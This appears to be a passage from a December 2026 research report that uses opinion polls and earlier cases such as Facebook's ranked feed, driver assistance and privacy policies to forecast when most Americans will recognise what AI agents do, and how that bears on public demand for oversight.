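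Groups can also move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. In the Rutgers series, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in the summer of 2026, while the share of Republicans who were confident rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. Similar changes could have occurred within the Quinnipiac University Poll's flat total.

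Much of the change in attitudes began before the resignation. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that by the end of June, young adults were more worried and less excited about AI than before. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, particularly among young adults. An increase in worry after September would therefore be evidence that the news had an effect only if it were faster than the existing trend.

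YouGov reported a rapid change at the time. In its poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes rising concern in Britain after the same week's warnings. These polls are the best evidence that the September news had a short-term effect. But YouGov polled people within days of alarming headlines, and their worry may have faded since.

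Two September polls asked about AI acting on its own, which is closer to perceived agency. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own and harm people. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The results are compatible because people could worry about both, but the Quinnipiac question asked them to choose one.

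People who chose humans in the second poll may understand autonomy well and think criminals are the bigger danger, while those who chose agents may be thinking of a film or a future system unlike the assistant on their phone. To find out whether incidents teach people what the products they use can do without approval, pollsters would need to ask them about this before the next incident.

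## How long the public took to understand earlier automated systems

Pollsters have hardly begun to ask what people think AI agents do without approval, so there is no trend to project forward. But researchers have measured public understanding of some older automated systems over several years. The best measurements cover Facebook's ranked feed, driver assistance in cars, and online tracking.

### Facebook's ranked feed

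Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. Software selects which posts appear in the feed and hides much of what a user's friends post. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, tested whether users knew this. They recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and income. All but one used Facebook at least once a day.

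The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a post with all her friends, then asked whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook hid anything and expected to see the post. If they missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled past it or hadn't logged in often enough. The study ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space, so these people were unaware of the software seven years after its launch. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 points, so slightly more than half of all users might have known.

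Some participants had attributed the software's choices to people they knew. Seven thought that friends whose posts never appeared didn't post. Others believed that a friend had decided not to share things with them because the two weren't close. This is an extreme form of under-attribution, because these participants did not know the system existed.

Of the 15 who did know, 12 had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much on Facebook to show it all. Only three had learned from other people or the news. Those who knew opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for the rest, but years of membership made no noticeable difference. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached.

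Eslami and colleagues then showed participants all their friends' posts next to the ones Facebook had selected. People who had used Facebook for years without noticing the filtering understood it within one session. Of the 30 who replied to an email two to six months later, 83% had changed how they used Facebook, for example by sorting posts by date.

Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* reports that 53% of 3,413 American Facebook users surveyed in 2018 said they did not understand why their feed included certain posts and not others. Among users aged 18 to 29, 59% said they had a good understanding, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over. The 53% does not show a fall in ignorance from the 62.5% in Eslami and colleagues' study, because the two studies measured different things. Eslami and colleagues tested whether people knew that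 a filter existed, while Pew took the filter for granted and asked people to rate their own understanding of it. Someone who knew about the filter but not how it worked would count as aware in the first study and as not understanding in the second.

### Driver assistance

Many cars can now steer and control their speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. Engineers call this Level 2 on the scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for AI agents. Such systems were in use by 2016, when a Tesla crashed fatally in Florida with Autopilot switched on.

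Teoh (2020) tested how the names of driver-assistance systems affect what drivers think is safe in *What's in a name?*. In a 2018 national telephone survey, 2,005 drivers each answered questions about two of five names, chosen at random. The questions did not mention the manufacturers. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

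Random assignment means that the names caused the difference, though people may have been reacting to what they had heard about Autopilot as well as to the word itself. Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent people who had used the system. This criticism is fair, because few of the drivers had experience with such technology.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem, however. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. In the survey, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Some of these drivers may have known the limits and accepted the risk. The systems' names can't fully explain the differences, since Super Cruise had the highest share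 even though its name misled fewer people than Autopilot's in the telephone survey. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex.

A later survey found that many regular users of partial automation did not know when their car would hand control back to them. In the survey, described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), 1,260 owners watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other. Most thought that their own system would stay on and keep helping if they did the same. This was true of the Ford and Nissan systems, but the Tesla and General Motors systems stop steering when the driver does this.

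Repeated surveys give some idea of how quickly the public is learning. The American motoring organisation AAA (2018) found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to be able to drive the car on their own. In January 2023 the figure was 22%, according to ITS Digest's *AAA: Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*. But the newer question added the words "without any supervision". A driver who expected the car to drive itself while they kept watch could have answered yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording may explain much of the fall.

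The research firm J.D. Power has a longer survey series, which asks American vehicle owners which of seven descriptions best defines a "fully automated, self-driving" vehicle. Two count as correct, so random guessing would be right 29% of the time. In the summer of 2021, 37% of owners chose a correct description (J.D. Power, 2021). The share was 35% in 2022 (J.D. Power, *Fully Automated, Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2022), then 38% in 2023 and 43% in 2024 (Boor, Rizk and colleagues, *Riding into the Future*, 2024). By April 2026 it was 58% (J.D. Power, *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026).

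Understanding of full automation therefore rose by six points in three years and then by 15 points in 20 months. J.D. Power does not explain the faster rise. Its index of comfort with self-driving vehicles was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, so people learned what full automation means without becoming more comfortable with it.

Most wrong answers in this series described driver assistance. Someone who gave one might believe that their car drives itself, or might just use "fully automated" to mean something more modest. Answers to another question are easier to interpret. In 2024, 16% wrongly believed that they could already buy or lease a fully self-driving vehicle, barely changed from 15% the year before. In the same survey, only 14% thought that self-driving taxis were already available, although Waymo was carrying passengers in some American cities.

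People also misjudged how well they understood these systems. In 2021, people who rated their knowledge highly chose a correct description less often (32%) than people who said they knew nothing (37%). *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety survey of 3,466 drivers, found that buyers of new cars rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control higher than buyers of used cars did, but both groups showed the same moderate understanding when tested. The daily AI users in the Rutgers survey were similarly overconfident.

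### Online tracking

The longest series is about privacy policies, which explain what websites do with visitors' data. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) cites research that found the share of websites posting a privacy policy rose from 48% in 1999 to 77% in 2001. Many of these policies allow the site to share or sell the data.

Turow, Hennessy and Draper compared six surveys of American internet users from 2003 to 2015. In each, more than half of the people who gave an answer thought that a site with a privacy policy wouldn't share their information without permission. In 2022, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues put the 2015 survey's statement about privacy policies to 2,014 adults. They found that 44% knew it was false, 33% thought it was true and 23% didn't know (*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, 2023).

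The published figures for the older surveys leave out people who were unsure. With those people included, about 22% of all respondents knew the right answer in 2009, 28% in 2012, 35% in 2015 and 44% in 2022, an average rise of less than two points a year. The comparison is approximate because the older surveys were done by telephone and the 2022 survey was mostly online.

The name "privacy policy" is again part of the problem. Turow told Pew Research Center that many people look only at the label, and that it sounds like a promise to protect privacy. People who believed it meant that had less reason to check. In 2012, 62% of them thought existing laws and practices gave reasonable protection, compared with 40% of people who knew what the label meant.

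People can also overestimate tracking. In 2022, only 16% of respondents knew that social media platforms don't listen to conversations through users' phones to sell advertisements, while 44% believed that some do. About as many (46%) knew that a website can follow users from one device to another without a login, a form of tracking that platforms do use.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives one measure per case. The driver assistance row uses J.D. Power's question because it has the longest series, but the evidence for the usual error comes mainly from the other surveys.

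| Case | Date of deployment | What people had to know | Share who knew | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranked feed | Launched in 2006 | Facebook hides some posts | 37.5% in 2013 | Not noticing the system |
| Driver assistance | In use by 2016 | What full automation means | 37% in 2021, 58% in 2026 | Expecting too much of the car |
| Online tracking | Privacy policies on 77% of sites by 2001 | A privacy policy doesn't stop a site sharing data | 22% in 2009, 44% in 2022 | Expecting too much protection |

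If public recognition means half of people, as in the worked example at the start, the lag was at least 21 years for privacy policies and at least two years for driver assistance. In June 2022, 26% of vehicle owners told J.D. Power that they used active driving assistance, so use had already passed the 20% threshold. The share of correct answers passed 50% between August 2024 and April 2026. The lag for driver assistance could be several years longer, depending on when use first reached 20%. This estimate also compares use of one level of automation with understanding of another. For Facebook, the 2013 sample is too small to show whether half of users knew by then.

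The lags range from two years to more than 21, which is too wide a range to give a typical figure. These cases are probably also slower than average, because researchers tend to survey topics they suspect the public misunderstands. They would not keep polling about a system that everyone understood within a month. All three cases are American, and the surveys tested different kinds of knowledge that are hard to compare, such as what a label means in law and what software does.

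### What makes learning slow or fast

The three cases differ in several features at once, so they can't show which feature affected how long the public took to understand each system. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

The Facebook study suggests that people learn faster when they can see both what a system has done and what it could have done instead. Page managers had figures that revealed the filtering, while ordinary users saw a feed with no sign that posts were missing. Many agents also show only the result. A traveller whose agent books a flight sees the booking but may never see the flights it rejected.

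Seeing that a system is acting doesn't necessarily teach people its limits, though. In another IIHS study from 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes whose dashboard showed whether the assistance was working. Most of those without training struggled to tell when the car had stopped steering. A brief introduction to the dashboard symbols helped many people notice, but they often couldn't explain why the steering had stopped. An agent's activity log could fail in the same way, as the one in Manus may have done. But an agent can also state in plain words that it has stopped or needs a decision, which is much clearer than a small grey steering wheel on a dashboard.

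The evidence is strongest for the effect of names on people's understanding, because Teoh's survey assigned the names at random. An AI product's name could lead people to overestimate or underestimate what it can do. "Agent" may suggest that a product is more independent than it is, while the familiar name "ChatGPT" doesn't indicate that the product can now spend money.

Personal danger seems to do less to correct people's misunderstandings than one might expect. Drivers risk their lives if they misjudge what their car can do, and many regular users in the 2022 survey had been forced to take over suddenly when the car did something unexpected, yet large shares were still comfortable treating it as self-driving. Most journeys presumably end safely, so a driver can hold a mistaken belief for a long time without being harmed by it. The same may be true of owners of a reliable agent. But when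 an agent makes a mistake that costs money, the owner can at least see the charge on a receipt, whereas Facebook users never learned which posts they had missed.

Press coverage has a mixed record too. After years of newspaper reports about crashes involving Autopilot, 42% of its regular users still said they were comfortable treating it as self-driving. In the Facebook study, few people had learned about the filter from the news. But neither study compared people who had followed the coverage with people who hadn't, so the coverage may have prevented some misunderstanding. News can make a product famous quickly, as it did with chatbots, but people had heard of Autopilot long before they understood what its drivers still have to do.

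The closest parallel also depends on who is dealing with the agent. Owners are like drivers, who know they have switched something on but may misjudge how much it will do. Customers who don't know that an agent is handling their insurance claim are more like the Facebook users who thought a friend had stopped posting, and they could go just as many years without finding out.

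## A forecast of the lag

AI agents will probably be in common use in the United States by early 2028, and half of American adults will probably recognise what they do by early 2030. That makes the lag a little under two years. These dates, and all forecasts below without a named source, are this report's own estimates from December 2026.

As in the worked example at the start, use counts as common once 20% of adults use agents, and recognition counts as public once 50% recognise them. The estimate could easily be wrong by a year or more, mostly because it has to rely on an assumed figure for how many people recognise agents today.

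### How quickly people heard about chatbots

Pew Research Center (2026) has the best record of how the public learned about a new kind of AI. The table shows the share of American adults who said they had heard "a lot" about AI and about AI chatbots.

| Survey | AI | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | – |
| August 2023 | 33% | – |
| August 2024 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2025 | 47% | – |
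| February 2026 | 48% | 44% |

The last two figures for AI are not quite comparable because in 2026 Pew dropped the question's opening sentence, which explained that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do.

A straight line is a poor way to extend shares like these, because it would eventually pass 100%. A logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, avoids this. It rises slowly while few people know about something, fastest when half of them do, and slowly again when only the least interested are left. Converting each share *p* into logits turns the curve into a straight line:

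logit = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A share of 50% is 0 logits, and lower shares are negative. The calculation for chatbots is:

- August 2024: ln(0.28 ÷ 0.72) = −0.94
- February 2026: ln(0.44 ÷ 0.56) = −0.24
- Rate: 0.70 logits in 1.5 years, or about 0.47 a year

At that rate, the share who had heard a lot about chatbots would have reached 50% around August 2026. The February survey had a margin of error of 1.6 points. If the 2024 survey had a similar margin, the true rate could be from about 0.40 to 0.54. Two surveys also can't show whether awareness follows a logistic curve, because a logistic curve can be fitted through any two points.

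Early growth can be a bad guide to later growth, as it was in the series on AI in general, which is long enough for a test. Awareness grew by 0.53 logits a year between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. At that rate, it would have reached 57% by June 2025, ten points above the actual figure.

Feelings about AI changed even less smoothly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026.

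The lag for chatbots depends on what counts as recognition. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT was 18% in July 2023 and 23% in early 2024, so it passed 20% around October 2023. If recognition means having heard a lot about chatbots, the lag was almost three years. But if having heard anything about ChatGPT is enough, recognition came before common use, since only 27% had heard nothing about it in July 2023. People may well hear of agents early too, but that would show only that they know the name.

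### From hearing about agents to knowing what they do

People can hear a lot about a technology and feel that they understand it without learning much. Gallup found that the share of adults who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% in 2025 to 68% in June 2026, yet the daily users in the Rutgers survey scored about as well as if they had guessed. The forecast therefore relies on the earlier cases in which researchers tested what people knew. The table converts those results into logits.

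| What people had heard or knew | Change | Logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about AI chatbots | 28% to 44%, 2024–2026 | 0.47 |
| Had heard a lot about AI | 26% to 47%, 2022–2025 | 0.37 |
| Knew what full automation of a car means, recent surveys | 43% to 58%, 2024–2026 | 0.36 |
| Knew what full automation of a car means, whole series | 37% to 58%, 2021–2026 | 0.18 |
| Knew that a privacy policy doesn't stop a site sharing data | 22% to 44%, 2009–2022 | 0.08 |

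The forecast uses 0.27 logits a year, halfway between the two rates for cars. People should learn about agents faster than they learned about privacy policies, because agents are in the news and their owners at least see what they buy. The rate for chatbots is probably too fast, because it measures only what people had heard.

The forecast also assumes that 30% of adults would choose the correct description of AI products today, a guess based loosely on the 28% in the Searchlight poll who knew how a chatbot produces an answer. The guess may be too low, since the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded from a poll that many Americans recognise what AI can already do. But people may say they recognise an ability when a pollster names it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

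At 0.27 logits a year, recognition would take 3.1 years to rise from 30% (−0.85 logits) to 50% (0 logits), reaching 50% in January 2030. The next table shows how this date changes under other assumptions.

| Share who recognise agents today | 0.18 logits a year | 0.27 logits a year | 0.47 logits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | August 2034 | January 2032 | November 2029 |
| 30% | August 2031 | January 2030 | September 2028 |
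| 40% | March 2029 | June 2028 | October 2027 |

The starting share matters about as much as the rate, and a single good poll could settle it.

The date of common use is also uncertain. In the survey that Rijo reported in September 2026, 8% of American adults used agentic AI. If that share grew as fast as ChatGPT use did between July 2023 and February 2026 (0.49 logits a year), it would pass 20% in November 2028. But ChatGPT reached 20% less than a year after its release, and agents would do so around July 2027 if they matched that pace from the launch of Muse. The forecast uses March 2028, halfway between the two dates.

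The lag is then 22 months, from March 2028 to January 2030. With the same starting share and the same date for common use, the lag would be six months if recognition grew as fast as awareness of chatbots did, and 41 months if recognition grew at the slower of the two rates for cars.

### When people might think of agents first

Another approach is to forecast the top-of-mind share, the share of people who name a thing first when asked an open question. Chatbots had a 29% share in February 2026, about 39 months after ChatGPT's release. If agents follow the same path, they would reach 29% around April 2028, counting from the first consumer agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, in January 2025. Counting from the mass-market agents of September 2026, they would reach it around December 2029.

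The earlier date, April 2028, looks unrealistic. Thirteen months after Operator came out, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named agents first. To reach 29% by April 2028, that share would have to grow by 2.0 logits a year, more than four times the rate at which people heard about chatbots. At the chatbot rate of 0.47 logits a year, agents would not reach 29% until 2035. That date is probably too late, because chatbots could not have reached 29% within 39 months if they had grown that slowly at first.

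The comparison also relies on a single survey. Pew Research Center first asked the question in February 2026, so chatbots may have reached 29% that month or much earlier.

A more basic reason to distrust both dates is that people may keep using old names for products that have changed. They still say "phone" for a device they mostly use for other things, and they may go on saying "ChatGPT", which Pew counts as a chatbot, for a product that books their flights. A reasonable estimate is that 3% of Americans will name agents first in February 2028, with a one in ten chance that the share reaches 29% by the end of 2029.

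### How earlier forecasts of opinion fared

Forecasters expected the public to take notice of AI faster than it did in 2025. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them with some experience in the field, what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The share had been about 0.4%. The median forecast was 2% and the result was about 0.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus, in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, was closer at 1.15%, but still nearly twice the result.

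AI Digest's forecasters overestimated how fast public concern would grow, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. If understanding behaves like concern, people who follow AI closely will tend to predict too short a lag. However, the question about the country's biggest problem measures how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, and someone can understand agents well and still be more worried about the price of food.

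Forecasts for later years still show a steep rise. In August 2025, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) had an estimate of 19.3% for January 2028. By July 2026 the estimate had fallen to 11.7%, but fewer forecasters were listed, so the fall may partly reflect who took part. The lower estimate is still almost 19 times the 2025 result.

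In March 2026, people betting play money on Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* put the chance at 66% for the 2028 election. That spring, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a poll covered by Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, though it had risen faster than any other issue over the year. In October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

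Another Metaculus question, *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023), used a looser idea of public attention. In July 2025, forecasters gave an even chance that concern would go mainstream by 26 April 2026. A forecast of recognition needs an exact question and a date, because one like this can look late or early depending on the definition of "mainstream". Most Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, but AI was still far down the list of voters' priorities in 2026.

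### Three scenarios for December 2028

Suppose that in December 2028 a pollster asks American adults the question proposed at the start, which is whether AI products only answer questions, turn to a person for important decisions, or work with no human oversight. Respondents can also say they are not sure. The answers would fit one of three scenarios.

| Scenario | Result of the survey | Probability |
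|---|---|---|
| Recognition stays slow | Under half choose the correct description, and "only answer questions" is a more common mistake than "no human oversight" | 50% |
| Recognition catches up | At least half choose the correct description | 30% |
| Perception overshoots | Under half choose the correct description, and "no human oversight" is the more common mistake | 20% |

People will most likely stay slow to recognise when they are using AI, because they learn so little about AI they can't see. Gallup estimated that 99% of Americans had used a product with AI, such as a weather app or streaming service, in the previous week, but nearly two-thirds did not realise it, according to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025).

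Public awareness of AI in Britain also varies by use. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* describes a survey in which 93% of adults knew about driverless cars and 90% about facial recognition in policing, but only 24% knew that AI is used to judge who can get a loan, and 18% knew about its use in welfare assessments. A driverless car is easy to picture, while a loan applicant gets much the same letter whether a clerk or a computer made the decision.

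This argument's weakness is that most of those systems never did anything their users would call an action. A streaming service that recommends a bad film wastes its user's evening, but an agent can spend its user's money. People may notice unexpected purchases much sooner than they noticed recommendations.

Mass use could also lead the public to recognize agents sooner. Little more than three years after ChatGPT's release, 44% of Americans use it, and agents won't need to find a new audience if companies add them to apps people already have. But only people who use AI can learn about agents this way. In February 2026, 51% of adults did not use chatbots, and only 20% of them thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year.

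A major incident could reach the others. The incidents of summer 2026 happened in tests, with models most people had never used. If a popular personal agent sent private messages to the wrong people in thousands of households, almost everyone would hear that a product on sale can act without asking. Concern rose 14 points within eight months in 2023, which shows that opinion can move that fast. The likelihood of such an incident is hard to estimate, and the probability of 30% allows for one without assuming it.

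Overshoot could come from the same incident, if people concluded that every AI product runs without supervision. Drivers made a similar mistake about cars. Companionship with chatbots may add to the overshoot, since people who think an AI has feelings also tend to think it more autonomous. According to YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* (2026), a fifth of that age group say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030. But friendship with a chatbot probably changes what people believe about its feelings more than whether they think it checks with anyone before it acts, so overshoot is the least likely of the three.

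The products may change before the survey. If companies remove the remaining approvals from personal agents, as Anthropic removed most of them from Claude Code, "no human oversight" could become the right answer for some products. Researchers would then have to check what is on sale in December 2028 before deciding which answers are wrong.

### Results that would count against the forecast

Awareness, attributed agency and working knowledge could change at different rates, so each needs its own forecast. The ranges below should contain the result four times out of five.

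| Measure | Comparable figure | Forecast for December 2028 | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness: have heard a lot about AI agents | 44% for chatbots, February 2026 | 35% | 20–55% |
| Attributed agency: average rating of language models for self-control, own motivations and own goals, from 0 to 100 | 43 in 2023 | 48 | 41–56 |
| Working knowledge: choose the correct description of AI products | 30% in December 2026 (assumed) | 42% | 25–60% |

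The awareness forecast is based on the age of the products. December 2028 is 27 months after the launch of Muse. If awareness of chatbots followed the logistic curve, about 33% of Americans had heard a lot about them 27 months after ChatGPT's release. Counting from the launch of Operator instead would give 52%. The forecast is closer to 33% because very few people used agents before September 2026.

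The amount of agency people attribute to AI is unlikely to change much, because ratings of mind in AI in the Sentience Institute's surveys rose only slightly after ChatGPT's release. Alarming news and agents that take the initiative in public view should both raise the ratings somewhat.

The working knowledge question needs careful wording, but respondents can understand the distinction it makes. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked 3,488 adults whether they were open to AI doing eight tasks on its own, with a final human review, or not at all. For translation, 26% would let AI work on its own, compared with 5% for decisions on insurance claims. Respondents evidently judged "on its own" task by task rather than using it to express general approval of AI. A pollster could keep those three options but ask what AI products do now, before any mention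 of agents.

A question about what people would allow an agent to do doesn't measure how well they understand agents. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans about letting an AI agent shop for them, and 56% would not allow it, while 24% would want to approve every transaction. A fall in the 56% could mean that people had learned how agents work, or only that they had come to trust the companies more.

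These results would show that the forecast, or part of it, was wrong:

- By June 2027, a national survey finds that more than 45% or fewer than 15% choose the correct description. The assumed starting share of 30% would then be badly off, and the dates based on it would have to change.
- In February 2028, more than 10% of Americans name agents first when they think of AI. The top-of-mind forecast would be wrong, and agents would have become a separate idea in people's minds much faster than expected.
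- In December 2028, the results fall outside the ranges in the table. If the three forecasts were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one miss even with well-chosen ranges, so two misses would be much stronger evidence than one.
- At any date, recognition passes 50% before use passes 20%. There would then be no lag at all by this definition. The chance of this is about 15%.

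If use has not reached 20% by the end of 2029, the forecast of common use will have been wrong, and it will be too early to say whether the public was slow to recognise agents.

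## Whether demand for oversight depends on understanding agents

Demand for oversight means public support for rules, checks or human approval over AI, and how much weight people give the issue when they vote or complain. If half of American adults do not recognise AI agents until about 2030, they may not ask anyone to supervise agents before then. Someone who thinks AI looks up answers in a database has no obvious reason to want a rule about what it may buy.

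A lag in public understanding could affect how much oversight people want, what kind they want, or how important the issue is to them compared with other issues. The 2026 polls give little sign that a lag reduces how much oversight people want. It is more likely to affect what kind they want.

### Support that came before understanding

In September 2026, 91% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% said it was very important. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Even if 40% of adults would choose the correct description of today's AI products, the highest starting share considered in the forecast, at least half of all adults would want guardrails without knowing what agents do.

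AP reported similar results from an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

People can want AI kept under human control for reasons that have little to do with the products on sale. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that his main worry was losing his job. He imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day, and also brought up *The Terminator*. Either worry could lead someone to ask for human control, even if they knew nothing about personal agents.

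A British survey gives more direct evidence because it measured both awareness and attitudes. NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK residents in November 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Fewer than a quarter of respondents knew about AI's use in loan decisions or welfare assessments. Most people evidently welcomed laws on AI without knowing about some of the uses those laws would cover.

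Saying that laws would be comforting is weaker than asking for them, but 89% supported an independent regulator in response to a more direct question in the institute's later polling, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, suggests that people who never use AI don't want less oversight than those who do. They should want less if people learn to want oversight by using AI.

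| Use of AI in the past month | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Government has done too much |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 13% |
| Up to a few times | 70% | 8% |
| Many times or almost every day | 63% | 6% |

The groups are small, so the eight-point gap in the middle column could be chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that heavy users want more regulation than other people. Use is also a poor measure of understanding, since daily users in the Rutgers survey knew hardly more about AI than other respondents.

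### Tasks people would not leave to AI

Many Americans object to AI acting alone when a pollster describes it to them. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens what they would let AI do without any human review or oversight, and 65% said they definitely would not let it fly a passenger plane they were on. Majorities also ruled out letting it pick military targets and fire on them (57%), drive on a family motorway trip (57%), decide on their job application (55%) or act for them in a legal dispute (55%).

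YouGov told respondents that the AI would act alone, so they could answer these questions without knowing that agents exist. They only had to judge what could go wrong.

The Rutgers survey found even stronger objections. It asked about decisions on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make any of these decisions alone, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, did not want AI involved at all. More would let AI assist, with 34% accepting its help in hiring and 26% in parole decisions.

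In YouGov's poll, 25% were definitely or probably willing to let AI alone decide whether they got a mortgage or loan, more than twice the share in the Rutgers survey. The results probably differ because Rutgers let people choose a role in which AI helps and a person decides. Some of those who told YouGov they would "probably" accept an AI decision might have preferred that option. If so, people who seem relaxed about autonomous AI may not have been offered human review as a choice.

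YouGov's respondents were most willing to let AI handle and reply to their calls and messages, or negotiate the price of a major purchase, though only 28% were willing in each case. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse are starting to do this kind of work. People insist on human review where a mistake could lead to a death or a lost job, and are somewhat more relaxed about the tasks that consumer agents took on first.

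Willingness also varies with use. Among people who use AI tools at least daily, 52% would let AI negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use them. The survey cannot show whether using AI made people comfortable with this or people who were already comfortable chose to use AI. But if experience does reduce the wish for review, public demand for oversight could fall as people get to know agents. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, notes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, which is consistent with this possibility. A public whose understanding lags might therefore want more human review than a well-informed one.

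### Where the demand comes from

Perceived risk and trust explain support for regulation without reference to agents. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock et al., 2025) used the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine what predicts support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI technologies. The analysis controlled for gender, race, income, education, political orientation and how often people came across AI or news about it.

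*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that people who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more tended to favour regulation. Those who had more trust in AI companies and AI systems tended to favour it less.

Someone can distrust a company, or fear for their job, while misunderstanding how AI works. Distrust is also common. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In July, 43% of adults thought that regulations drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

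Bullock and colleagues used a survey taken before agents were on general sale. It recorded people's views only once, so it cannot show that a person who comes to see more risk will then want more regulation. The analysis also did not include a measure of how well people understood AI's autonomy, so understanding might help explain support for regulation beyond what risk and trust explain.

Perceived risk also explains only part of the demand for oversight. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in the spring of 2026, 83% of Americans who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. People can want rules for a technology they like, just as they can support both flying and aircraft inspections.

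Seeing AI as more autonomous does not necessarily make people want more restrictions on it. In the Corion experiments, describing an assistant as autonomous made it seem slightly more threatening but did not raise support for bans. However, a global ban is a sweeping measure, and participants might have been more willing to support a rule requiring such an assistant to ask before it acts.

The danger people have in mind may still affect the remedy they want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people misusing AI and 33% about autonomous agents. People worried about misuse might want companies to check who their customers are and block dangerous requests, while those worried about agents might want approval steps and a reliable way to stop agents.

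Both groups could tell a pollster that guardrails are very important, and a question about guardrails would not reveal how different their wishes are.

### How much the support is worth

People can tell a pollster that AI needs guardrails without giving anything up. The large majorities who say so could disappear if guardrails required a sacrifice, or their opinion could have no effect on how they vote.

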